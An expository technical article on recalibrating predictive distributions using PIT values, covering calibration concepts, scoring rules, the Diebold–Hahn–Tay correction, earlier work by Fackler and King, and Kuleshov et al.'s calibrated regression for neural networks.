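# Recalibrating Predictive Distributions by Regression on Past Forecasts and Outcomes

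## What is a predictive distribution, and when is it calibrated?

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution that a forecaster issues for an outcome nobody has seen yet, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation. Unlike a point forecast, which gives a single value, it assigns a probability to every range of values, so a user can see how far off the best guess might be. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) gave weather prediction, the Bank of England's inflation report and financial risk management as examples of work that relies on such forecasts.

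Predictive distributions often have regular errors, such as being too narrow or slightly too high month after month. Recalibration measures this pattern in past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to correct the next forecast. The econometricians Francis Diebold, Jinyong Hahn and Anthony Tay proposed a method for this in 1999, and Volodymyr Kuleshov, Nathan Fenner and Stefano Ermon brought the approach to machine learning in 2018. Recalibration requires a definition of a correct distribution that works when each outcome is a single number.

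A forecast for time t can take any of three forms. The density p_t is a curve, and the area under it between two values is the probability of an outcome between them. The cumulative distribution P_t adds up that area from the left, so P_t(y) is the probability of an outcome at or below y. Quantiles convert probabilities back to values, so the 0.9 quantile is the y at which P_t(y) = 0.9. For example, a normal temperature forecast with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 1 has a 0.05 quantile of 18.36 and a 0.95 quantile of 21.64, and the range between them is the central 90% prediction interval. The outcome also has a true cumulative distribution F_t and density f_t, but nobody ever observes these. The forecaster sees only y_t, one draw from F_t.

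A forecast archive stores each P_t with the y_t that followed. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, used an archive of weekly US influenza forecasts from 27 models over nine seasons, for the whole country and for ten regions. Gneiting and colleagues used 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border.

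### The PIT value

Each entry in an archive pairs a distribution with a number, which makes entries hard to compare. The probability integral transform, or PIT, reduces the pair to one number:

z_t = P_t(y_t)

The probability integral transform (PIT) value is the probability that the forecast assigned to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. It is 0.5 when the outcome is at the forecast's median, and close to 1 when the outcome is far above anything the forecaster thought likely.

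Suppose the forecast is correct, so that P_t = F_t, and F_t is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for any u between 0 and 1:

Pr(z_t ≤ u) = Pr(F_t(y_t) ≤ u) = Pr(y_t ≤ F_t⁻¹(u))
= F_t(F_t⁻¹(u)) = u

So z_t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A tenth of the PIT values fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This holds whatever the shape of F_t, so PIT values from a calm day and a stormy day can go into the same histogram.

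Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, worked out what happens when the forecast is wrong. The PIT value then has the density

q_t(z) = f_t(P_t⁻¹(z)) / p_t(P_t⁻¹(z)),

which is the true density divided by the forecast density, at the outcome whose PIT value is z. Where the ratio is above 1, outcomes turn up more often than the forecaster allowed for. Diebold and colleagues also proved that a run of correct one-step-ahead forecasts produces PIT values that are independent of one another as well as uniform, even if the outcomes themselves depend heavily on the past. Their proof writes the joint density of the PIT values as a product of such ratios, one per period, and each ratio equals 1 when the forecasts are correct.

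For counts and other discrete outcomes, P_t rises in jumps, so the PIT value of a correct forecast is not uniform. Statisticians make it uniform again by drawing the PIT value uniformly at random from within the jump at y_t.

### An overconfident forecaster

A forecaster can predict the correct mean every day and still be overconfident. For example, the forecast for day t might be a normal distribution with mean m_t and standard deviation 1, when the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean m_t and standard deviation 2.

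The PIT value here is Φ(y_t − m_t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If m_t is 20, an outcome of 21 has a PIT value of 0.84. An outcome of 22 has a PIT value of 0.98, although it is only one true standard deviation above the mean. An outcome of 17 has a PIT value of 0.001. Under the forecaster's distribution, an outcome that low or lower should occur about once in 740 days, but it actually occurs about once in 15.

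Over many days, the PIT values concentrate near 0 and 1. In a histogram with ten equal bins, each bin should hold 10% of the values, but the lowest and highest bins hold 26% each and the two middle bins about 5% each, giving a U shape. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval, is too low for the same reason. The forecaster's 90% interval, m_t ± 1.645, extends only 0.82 true standard deviations on either side of the mean, so a normal outcome falls inside it about 59% of the time. The 50% interval has a larger relative shortfall, with coverage of about 26%.

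Gneiting and colleagues associate a hump in the middle of the PIT histogram with distributions that are too wide, and a triangular histogram with distributions that are too high or too low. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, use the variance of the PIT values to judge whether a forecast has the right width. A uniform variable has variance 1/12, or about 0.083, and they call a forecast underdispersed (too narrow) when its PIT values have a larger variance than that. The overconfident forecaster's PIT values have a variance of about 0.148. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, pointed out that one could equally measure the variance after converting PIT values to a normal scale, and they gave a case where the two measures disagree.

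The coverage of a single interval is a weaker check of calibration than the whole histogram. In the wind data, the 90% intervals of a standard time-series model covered 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%.

### Ideal, auto-calibrated and probabilistically calibrated forecasts

Correct forecasts have uniform PIT values, but so do some forecasts that are nearly useless. One example is what meteorologists call a climatological forecast, which ignores all current information and gives the long-run distribution of outcomes every day. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each day has its own mean μ_t, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal around μ_t with variance 1. Over all days, the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and the climatological forecaster issues that distribution every time. The PIT values are uniform and every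 interval has the right coverage, even though the forecast for a day with μ_t = 2 is the same as the forecast for a day with μ_t = −2.

Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast *ideal* relative to a body of information if it equals the true distribution of the outcome given that information. The normal distribution with mean μ_t and variance 1, issued by someone who sees μ_t, is ideal relative to μ_t. The climatological forecast is also ideal, relative to no information.

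Diebold and colleagues showed that every user does at least as well with the true distribution as with any other forecast, whatever losses that user faces. When two forecasts are both wrong, a user who needs only the mean may prefer one, while a user who cares about the size of swings may prefer the other.

Auto-calibration depends only on forecasts and outcomes, not on the forecaster's information. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines a forecast as auto-calibrated if the distribution of the outcome, given the forecast, equals the forecast. For example, the outcomes on all days that received the same predictive distribution must follow that distribution. Equivalently, the forecast is ideal relative to the information it contains. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) says that a user with no other relevant information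 should take such a forecast "as is". The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated because it always issues the same distribution and the outcomes follow it. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (Song, Diethe and colleagues, 2019) introduced the same property to machine learning as distribution calibration.

Probabilistic calibration requires only that the PIT values be uniform over all cases together. Every interval between two stated quantiles then has its nominal coverage on average. Auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration, but the converse is false because errors in different forecasts can cancel. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives an example in which the outcome falls in a low, middle or high range, spread evenly within each, and the forecaster issues each of three distributions equally often.

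| Forecast | Stated chance of low / middle / high (%) | Actual chance (%) | PIT values in each quarter of 0 to 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 25 / 25 / 10 / 40 |
| B | 25 / 50 / 25 | 10 / 80 / 10 | 10 / 40 / 40 / 10 |
| C | 25 / 25 / 50 | 40 / 10 / 50 | 40 / 10 / 25 / 25 |
| All cases | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

The pooled PIT histogram is perfectly flat, even though forecast B gives the middle range a 50% probability and the outcome lands there 80% of the time when B is issued.

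Auto-calibration is the property a user would want, but Resin and colleagues judge it very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes. This is because a model that issues a slightly different mean and standard deviation each time usually has only one outcome to compare with each distribution, a problem Song and colleagues encountered when they tried to estimate corrections. Yes-or-no outcomes avoid this difficulty because the forecast is a single probability and the two kinds of calibration coincide.

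The term "quantile calibration" has different meanings in different fields. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon use it for their target, and *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that for continuous, strictly increasing forecasts this amounts to uniform PIT values, which is probabilistic calibration. Resin and colleagues use the term for a stricter condition, which must hold separately for each value of the stated quantile.

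### Sharpness and scores

The climatological forecast lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good. For example, the overconfident forecaster's 90% intervals are too narrow, with a width of 3.29 when correct ones would be 6.58. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Strähl and Ziegel report that not everyone thinks sharpness is needed as a separate criterion.

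The recommendation also depends on which kind of calibration is meant. Gneiting and colleagues constructed forecasts that have uniform PIT values but are, on average, sharper than the true distributions. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 on volatile days and 0.25 on calm days, with equal numbers of each. Their construction allows forecasts with standard deviations of about 0.79 and 0.40, which are too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm days. These errors offset each other in the PIT histogram, but the average forecast variance is lower than the true average.

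Scoring rules put calibration and sharpness into one number. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they actually believe. The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, log p_t(y_t), and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the squared distance between P_t and the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, added up over all values x:

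CRPS = ∫ (P_t(x) − 1{y_t ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y_t ≤ x} is 1 when x is at least y_t and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the outcome. Sign conventions vary between authors. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that most recent work treats every score as a penalty, which reverses the sign of the log score.

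The log score penalizes large misses much more heavily than the CRPS does. If the overconfident forecaster misses by 3 degrees, the log score is −5.4 and the CRPS is 2.4. If the miss is 6 degrees, the log score is −18.9 and the CRPS is 5.4. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice between them matters.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days of forecasts from an ideal forecaster, a climatological forecaster and two others. All four PIT histograms looked flat, but the forecasters' scores differed. The "unfocused" forecaster issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised it, picks at random among three faulty distributions, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

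| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the four, while the width of the intervals and both scores put the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last.

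### Independent and exchangeable cases

Learning from an archive requires some assumption that past cases resemble the next one. Usually the cases are assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a weaker condition, exchangeability, under which the joint distribution of the cases is the same in any order. Exchangeable cases all share one distribution, but they need not be independent. For example, if someone picks one of two differently weighted coins at random and tosses it many times, the order of the tosses carries no information, but each toss gives evidence about which coin it is and so about the other tosses.

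Daily forecasts seldom meet either condition, and Strähl and Ziegel call the assumption of independent cases unrealistic in most forecasting situations. Diebold and colleagues simulated financial returns in which volatile days cluster together, estimated the long-run distribution from the first 4,000 days, and used it as the forecast for each of the next 4,000. The PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat. But the squared deviations of the PIT values from their mean were correlated from one day to the next, because a stretch of volatile days pushes successive PIT values towards 0 or 1.

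## How can past forecasts and outcomes correct the next forecast?

Recalibration extends to whole distributions a technique that economists already used for point forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, plotted past outcomes against past forecasts and fitted a straight line:

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

If α is 0 and β is 1, the fitted line, α + β × forecast, leaves the forecast unchanged. A forecaster who is always too low by the same amount has a positive α, and one who guesses too low when outcomes are high and too high when they are low has a β above 1. In both cases the line gives a better forecast than the original. A group of business forecasters who predicted US gross national product for each year from 1953 to 1963 were about $11 billion too low on average. Their fitted line was 33.3 + 0.95 × forecast, so a forecast of $450 billion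 would become $461 billion. Over those eleven years, the line would have cut the root mean square error from $16.7 billion to about $12.5 billion. Mincer and Zarnowitz expected such gains to carry over to later years only if the forecasting method and the process behind the outcomes stayed basically the same.

Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1998) proposed an analogous step for densities in *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration*. They replaced the scatter of forecasts and outcomes with the series of PIT values, and the fitted line with an estimate of how those values are distributed. Diebold and colleagues had sketched this step a month earlier, at the end of their paper on evaluating density forecasts. The journal version of the 1998 working paper was published in 1999 as *Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation And Calibration In Financial Risk Management*.

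### The correction identity

A single forecast has density p and a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution P. The outcome y has true density f, and its PIT value z = P(y) has density q.

The probability that the outcome lands in a very short interval from y to y + dy is f(y) dy. This happens exactly when the PIT value lands between P(y) and P(y + dy), an interval of length p(y) dy, and the probability of that is q(P(y)) p(y) dy. Both expressions give the probability of the same event, so they are equal, and dividing by dy gives

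f(y) = p(y) q(P(y)).

This comes from solving the change-of-variables formula for PIT values, q = f/p, for f. It multiplies the forecast density by q, so where q is 2, it doubles the density at the corresponding y.

The cumulative form follows by adding up the corrected density from the left. Substituting u = P(x), so that du = p(x) dx, gives

F(y) = ∫ p(x) q(P(x)) dx (over x from −∞ to y)
= ∫ q(u) du (over u from 0 to P(y))
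= Q(P(y)).

The recalibration map Q converts the forecaster's stated probability of an outcome at or below y into the true probability. Its inverse corrects quantiles, so the corrected 0.95 quantile is the original forecast's quantile at level Q⁻¹(0.95).

Q is unknown, so the forecaster must estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes. The simplest estimate of Q(u) is the share of past PIT values at or below u. To correct tomorrow's forecast P, the forecaster replaces P(y), the forecast probability of an outcome at or below y, with the share of past PIT values at or below P(y). A histogram or a smooth curve fitted to the PIT values can also estimate Q.

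The procedure needs only the issued distributions and the outcomes. Diebold and colleagues took forecasts as given, whatever their origin, because many come from surveys or the prices of financial options, without a fitted model.

The correction cannot give probability to outcomes that had none in the original forecast. If p(y) is 0, then p(y) q(P(y)) is also 0, so a forecast that rules out negative inflation will still rule it out after recalibration.

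The corrected forecast has cumulative distribution Q(P(y)), so its PIT value is Q(z). If Q is the true distribution of z, then Q(z) is uniform, for the same reason that the PIT values of a correct forecast are uniform.

### Correcting the overconfident forecaster

The overconfident forecaster states half the true standard deviation, and the PIT value is z = Φ(y − m_t), so

Q(u) = Pr(Φ(y − m_t) ≤ u) = Pr(y − m_t ≤ Φ⁻¹(u)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2).

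The last step holds because y − m_t is normal with standard deviation 2. Putting the forecast into the map gives

Q(P_t(y)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(Φ(y − m_t))/2) = Φ((y − m_t)/2),

which is the true distribution. The multiplier is q(u) = ½ exp(3x²/8), with x = Φ⁻¹(u). It halves the density at the mean and raises it steeply in the tails. With a mean of 20 degrees, the correction has the following effect.

| Temperature | Stated chance of this or lower | Corrected chance | Multiplier on the density |
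|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 14.6 |
| 18 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.24 |
| 19 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.73 |
| 20 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| 21 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.73 |
| 22 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 2.24 |
| 23 | 99.9% | 93.3% | 14.6 |

The corrected 0.95 quantile is the original quantile at level Q⁻¹(0.95) = Φ(2 × 1.645) = 0.9995, which is 3.29 degrees above the mean. The forecaster expected the temperature to exceed this value once in 2,000 days. The 90% interval therefore widens from m_t ± 1.645 to m_t ± 3.29, and its coverage rises from 59% to 90%. On a day with mean 20, the interval changes from 18.36–21.64 to 16.71–23.29.

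This calculation uses the exact Q, and an estimate from an archive would differ from it by chance. Diebold and colleagues cautioned that with limited data the "improved" forecast might be worse than the original, because the estimate of q could be very poor. They expected this to matter little in finance, where samples are large.

### Why a single map needs i.i.d. PIT values

The identity f = p · q(P) holds for any forecast in any period, provided that q is the density of that period's PIT value. On its own, it doesn't give us next period's true density, because the density of next period's PIT value is also unknown. But if the PIT values are i.i.d., next period's value has the same density as the earlier ones, so we can estimate that density from past forecasts and outcomes.

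If the PIT values do not share one distribution, pooling the archive gives an average of several distributions. If they share a distribution but depend on one another, recent values help predict the next one, and the pooled distribution leaves out that information.

Suppose a forecaster gets the mean right and always states a standard deviation of 1, while the true standard deviation is 2 on volatile days and 0.5 on calm days, with equal numbers of each. The pooled archive gives

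Q(u) = ½ Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2) + ½ Φ(2Φ⁻¹(u)),

and the corrected 90% interval is m_t ± 2.56. This covers 80% of outcomes on volatile days and practically all of them on calm days, which averages out to 90%.

Whether this correction is good depends on the order of the days. If each day is volatile or calm at random, independently of the others, the PIT values are i.i.d. Past outcomes then can't be used to predict which kind of day comes next, and the mixture is the true distribution for someone who has only that record. If volatile days come in long stretches, recent PIT values near 0 and 1 show that one is under way. But the correction still gives the interval m_t ± 2.56, which misses 20% of outcomes during the stretch. Methods for dependent data relax the i.i.d. requirement.

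A recalibration map cannot remove serial dependence among the PIT values, because it replaces each value z_t with Q(z_t). If large PIT values tended to follow large ones before the correction, they still do afterwards.

If forecasts depend only on past outcomes, i.i.d. uniform PIT values guarantee that each forecast is the true distribution given those outcomes. This is because past PIT values and past outcomes then determine each other, so a PIT value that is independent of earlier PIT values is also independent of everything the forecaster knew. The guarantee no longer holds if the forecaster has other information, such as a barometer reading. Climatological forecasts can have i.i.d. uniform PIT values, in which case the estimated map is close to Q(u) = u and recalibration leaves the forecasts as uninformative as before.

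### Right location and scale, wrong shape

Diebold and colleagues gave a sufficient condition for i.i.d. PIT values. It concerns location-scale families, which are sets of distributions that differ only by a shift and a stretch, as normal distributions do. Suppose that each outcome is

y_t = μ_t + σ_t ε_t,

where the location μ_t and the scale σ_t depend on past information, and the shocks ε_t are i.i.d. with cumulative distribution G. The forecaster gets μ_t and σ_t right for every period but assumes that the shocks have some other distribution, H. Then the forecast is

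P_t(y) = H((y − μ_t)/σ_t),

and its PIT value is

z_t = P_t(y_t) = H((y_t − μ_t)/σ_t) = H(ε_t).

The location and scale cancel, so each PIT value is the same fixed function of that period's shock. Since the shocks are i.i.d., the PIT values are too. They are uniform only if H = G.

The correction then recovers the truth exactly. The PIT values have the distribution Q(u) = Pr(H(ε_t) ≤ u) = G(H⁻¹(u)), which gives

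Q(P_t(y)) = G(H⁻¹(H((y − μ_t)/σ_t))) = G((y − μ_t)/σ_t) = F_t(y).

A forecaster can make certain mistakes about location and scale and still meet the condition. If the stated scale is always c times the true one, and the stated location is always too high by b true scale units, the PIT value is H((ε_t − b)/c), which is still a fixed function of the shock. The overconfident forecaster is the case c = ½ and b = 0. But if the bias is exactly one degree every day and the scale changes, the PIT values follow different distributions on different days, because one degree is a large error on a calm day and a small one on a volatile day.

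The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, correct forecasts whose skewness changes every day do not belong to one location-scale family, but their PIT values are i.i.d. and uniform.

Financial returns come close to meeting the condition. Simple models track their changing volatility fairly well, but large moves are more common than a normal distribution implies. In their simulation of clustered volatility, Diebold and colleagues also forecast the later 4,000 days with a model that had the right volatility equation but assumed normal shocks. The PIT histogram had a hump in the middle and small peaks at both ends, and the correlations of the PIT values over time gave no sign that the model had missed changes in volatility. They got much the same result for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1979 to 1995, using a model estimated on data from 1962 to 1978. In both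 cases, a single map could correct the error in the forecasts.

To check the condition on real data, they recommended plotting the autocorrelations (correlations between values some number of periods apart) of the PIT values and of their squared, cubed and fourth-power deviations from the mean. Correlation in the PIT values suggests that the forecasts miss changes in the outcome's mean, and correlation in the squared deviations that they miss changes in its volatility.

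### Several variables at once

A bank that holds both marks and yen needs a joint forecast, because losses on the two may come together. Diebold and colleagues handled this by splitting the joint density into a chain of one-variable densities. For two variables,

p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁),

where p(y₂ | y₁) is the forecast for the second variable once the first is known. Each part gives a PIT value: z₁ from the forecast for y₁, and z₂|₁ from the conditional forecast for y₂. If the joint forecast is correct, both series are i.i.d. and uniform, and so is the single series that interleaves them. The correction is

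f(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁, y₂) q(z₁, z₂|₁),

where q is now the joint density of the two PIT values. It splits in the same way, into q(z₁) for the first variable and q(z₂|₁ | z₁) for the second. The correction for the yen may therefore depend on where the mark landed. Correcting each series with a map of its own is enough only if the two PIT values are independent.

Diebold and colleagues also wrote the cumulative form F = Q(P) for joint distributions, but it holds only for one conditional distribution at a time. Even when a joint forecast is correct, its cumulative probability at the outcome is not uniformly distributed. For two independent variables, it is the product of two independent uniform variables, which falls below 0.25 about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a uniform variable. A single map fitted to these products would therefore change a forecast that needed no correction.

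N variables can be ordered in N! ways, and each order gives its own set of PIT values. Diebold and colleagues saw these sets as a wealth of information for checking forecasts. Dovern and Manner (2020) object that the results of the established tests, most of which follow this approach, depend on the order, so a researcher could report only the order that gives the preferred result.

### Half-hourly exchange rates in 1996

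Diebold and colleagues tried the method on the exchange rates of the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar. They computed half-hour returns from the bid and ask quotes that banks posted during 1996, leaving out weekends, which gave 12,575 returns for each currency. Before forecasting, they removed slight predictability in the mean return and the regular daily pattern in volatility, which includes a lull during the Japanese lunch hour.

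The forecasts came from RiskMetrics, a method of the bank JP Morgan that was a popular benchmark in risk management. It assumes that the two returns are jointly normal and updates each variance by

σ²_t = λσ²_{t−1} + (1 − λ)y²_{t−1},

with a similar formula for the covariance. The decay factor λ sets how quickly the forecaster forgets. With the typical value of 0.95, the weight on a past return halves about every seven hours in half-hourly data.

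Diebold and colleagues used the first half of the year for estimation and the second half for testing. With λ = 0.95, the PIT histograms were far from flat, which suggested that the assumption of normality was wrong. The squared PIT values were also strongly correlated over time, which meant that the variances adapted too slowly. A recalibration map could have corrected the histograms but not the correlation.

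They therefore changed the forecasts before correcting them. They tried different decay factors and chose 0.83, which made the PIT values in the first half of the year appear closest to i.i.d. With this factor, the weight on a past return halves in under two hours. In the second half of the year, the squared PIT values from these forecasts showed little or no correlation, but the histograms still had the wrong shape, which is the pattern the location-scale condition calls for. They then used the empirical distribution of the first half's PIT values as Q to correct the forecasts for the second half. The corrected histograms were much flatter, and the correlations stayed as low as before.

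The evidence is histograms and correlograms, which are plots of autocorrelations. Diebold and colleagues did not compute a log score or any other score for the corrected forecasts, so the study does not measure how much the correction improved them. The PIT values of the corrected forecasts are Q(z_t), so the second-half histograms are flat whenever the original PIT values z_t have about the same distribution in both halves of the year. The result shows that the error in shape was stable from one half of 1996 to the other, for two currencies and one forecasting method.

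The test was also not fully out of sample. The reported degrees of freedom for the time-of-day regression imply that it used data from the whole year, so the second half had already been adjusted using some information from that half. This probably has little effect on the shape of the histograms. The printed sizes of the two halves, 6,234 and 6,431, add up to 90 more than the total, and the second number looks like a typo for 6,341.

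### Earlier versions of the idea

In a footnote, Diebold and colleagues traced the one-variable correction back at least to the agricultural economists Paul Fackler and Robert King. They presented the multivariate version and the condition for i.i.d. PIT values as their own additions.

Fackler and King studied the probabilities implied by option prices. An option on cattle futures pays out if the price ends up beyond a set level, so the prices of options at several levels imply a distribution for the cattle price on the day the options expire. In *The Evaluation of Probability Distributions with Special Emphasis on Price Distributions*, a paper from the late 1980s, they wrote the corrected distribution as F(X) = H(G(X)), where G is the original distribution and H is the distribution of its PIT values. This is the same formula as F = Q(P). They called H the calibration function, a term they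 took from Curtis, Ferrell and Solomon's 1985 work on subjective probability. They estimated H by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 that includes the uniform distribution.

They calculated the implied distributions for 13 cattle contracts and 12 soybean contracts eight, six and four weeks before expiry. For cattle, the PIT values were compatible with a uniform distribution. For soybeans, the twelve PIT values from eight weeks before expiry, calculated with the standard option-pricing formula, all lay between 0.097 and 0.601. If the distributions had been right, the chance of all twelve being below 0.601 would have been about 1 in 450. The fitted H was concentrated in the middle, so the option prices had implied too much variation in soybean prices. Fackler and King's later article, *Calibration of Option-Based Probability Assessments in Agricultural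 Commodity Markets* (1990), covered four commodities. It again found that the distributions were reliable for live cattle and overstated volatility for soybeans. The distributions for corn were also reliable, while those for hog prices were too low.

Part of such an error may come from risk premiums rather than poor forecasting, because option prices reflect what traders will pay to avoid risk as well as what they expect. A map from past PIT values corrects for both sources of error without separating them. The correction also assumes that the map stays the same over time. Fackler and King warned that this assumption is not harmless, particularly when the forecaster can learn from earlier results, and that a few outcomes may not be enough to test it.

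The same idea appeared in software engineering that year, in Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues' *Recalibrating Software Reliability Models* (1990). Forecasts in this field are distributions of how long a program will run before its next failure, and different models often disagree about the same program. Brocklehurst and colleagues plotted the empirical distribution of a model's past PIT values, which they called the u-plot, and passed the model's next prediction through a smoothed version of that curve. The corrected predictions use only past failures, so users can judge them against later failures as they would the original ones.

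## What does calibrated regression do?

In machine learning, the correction Q(P) came out of work on classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) aimed to correct the prediction intervals of Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its parameters and averages its predictions over that distribution, which gives a predictive distribution for each outcome. For a large network, researchers can only approximate this average, and they often assume that outcomes are normally distributed when they are not. A 90% interval may then contain far fewer than 90% of outcomes. Other remedies available in 2018 required changes to the network, but Kuleshov and colleagues wanted one that worked on any trained model.

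### From classifiers to numerical outcomes

Their starting point was Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines. These classifiers separate two classes with a boundary, and their raw output is a case's distance from the boundary, which is not a probability. Platt fitted an S-shaped curve to past distances and classes, and the curve converts a new distance into a probability. The same step can repair a classifier whose stated probabilities are wrong. It replaces a stated probability p with

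R(p) = Pr(y = 1 | forecast = p).

If rain fell on 60% of the days that had an 80% forecast, R(0.8) is 0.6.

For numerical outcomes, Kuleshov and colleagues defined calibration through quantiles. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of outcomes at or below the stated p-quantile approaches p as the number of cases T grows:

(1/T) Σ 1{y_t ≤ P_t⁻¹(p)} → p

This is probabilistic calibration expressed in observed frequencies, because an outcome is at or below the p-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at or below p. The map that produces it is

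R(p) = Pr(y ≤ P⁻¹(p)) = Pr(z ≤ p),

which is the recalibration map Q. If only 80 of 100 past outcomes fell below the stated 95% quantile, the corrected forecast gives that value a cumulative probability of 80%.

Recalibration gives a weaker guarantee for numerical outcomes than for classifiers. A classifier's map is fitted by comparing cases that received the same forecast, so the corrected probabilities are auto-calibrated. The map for numerical outcomes is fitted to all forecasts pooled together, whatever their means and widths, and gives only probabilistic calibration. Kuleshov and colleagues note that a climatological forecast meets their definition, and they ask for sharpness as well.

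### Algorithm 1 on five cases

Their Algorithm 1 needs a fitted model and a calibration set of cases with known outcomes. It first computes the PIT value z_t of each case, then the share of all PIT values at or below z_t. Finally, it fits a regression that predicts this share from z_t. The fitted curve, R, turns a new forecast P into R(P).

Suppose the overconfident forecaster, who always states a standard deviation of 1 degree, has a record of five days.

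| Day | Forecast mean | Outcome | PIT value | Share of PIT values at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17.9 | 0.018 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 18 | 19.5 | 0.933 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 21 | 21.1 | 0.540 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 19 | 17.7 | 0.097 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 22 | 24.4 | 0.992 | 1.0 |

The regression predicts the fifth column from the fourth. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression because the true map can never decrease. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. In order of PIT value, the target values in the fifth column are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They already increase, so the curve passes through all of them.

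This happens with any calibration set, because a larger PIT value cannot have a smaller share of values at or below it. Utpala and Rai (2020) pointed this out in *Quantile Regularization*. In a classifier, the targets are zeros and ones that do not increase steadily with the score, so isotonic regression averages neighbouring cases. Here the counting step has already done the averaging, so the regression returns the counts unchanged.

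R is therefore the empirical distribution of the past PIT values, which is the simplest estimate of Q. The corrected forecast R(P) is the cumulative form of the 1999 correction, and Diebold and colleagues had used the same empirical estimate on their exchange-rate forecasts. Kuleshov and colleagues cite neither that work nor Fackler and King's. Later papers often leave out the regression. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, describe the empirical distribution as equivalent and simpler. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2025) presents it as the standard estimator before extending recalibration to several outcomes at once.

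The empirical distribution and isotonic regression differ slightly between the fitted points, where the first is a step function and the second usually interpolates with straight lines. Suppose tomorrow's forecast has a mean of 20 degrees and gives a probability of 0.84 for 21 degrees or lower. The step function corrects this to 0.60 and the straight line to 0.75, while the true value is 0.69. With thousands of PIT values, the two versions are almost the same. Using another kind of regression, such as an S-shaped curve, gives a smoothed version of the same distribution.

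### What was new in 2018

Diebold and colleagues' earlier method also worked with forecasts from any source, but they wrote for people who forecast a series over time. Kuleshov and colleagues wrote for users of machine-learning models, which produce a forecast for each set of inputs, and showed that their procedure can recalibrate a trained neural network without changing it. The procedure can also produce distributions for a model that gives only point forecasts.

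They proposed a calibration plot, which shows the share of PIT values at or below p against p itself, for a set of levels such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. This is the curve that Brocklehurst and colleagues had called the u-plot in 1990. The accompanying score was more useful for comparing models:

calibration error = Σ w_j (p_j − p̂_j)²

Here p_j is a level, p̂_j is the share of PIT values at or below it, and w_j is a weight, which they set to 1. For the overconfident forecaster and the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the error is 0.113, and most of it comes from the outer levels.

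The score is a sum, so it grows with the number of levels. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts score above zero on average, because the shares vary by chance. With nine levels and n independent test cases, their expected score is 1.65/n, or about 0.034 for 49 cases.

### The 2018 experiments

The main test used eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases each from the UCI repository, a standard collection for machine-learning benchmarks. Kuleshov and colleagues held out a random quarter of each dataset for testing and averaged the results over five random splits. They recalibrated a Bayesian linear regression and a neural network with two layers of 128 units. The network used dropout, which switches off units at random. Its forecast was a normal distribution with the mean and variance of repeated predictions, each made with different units switched off.

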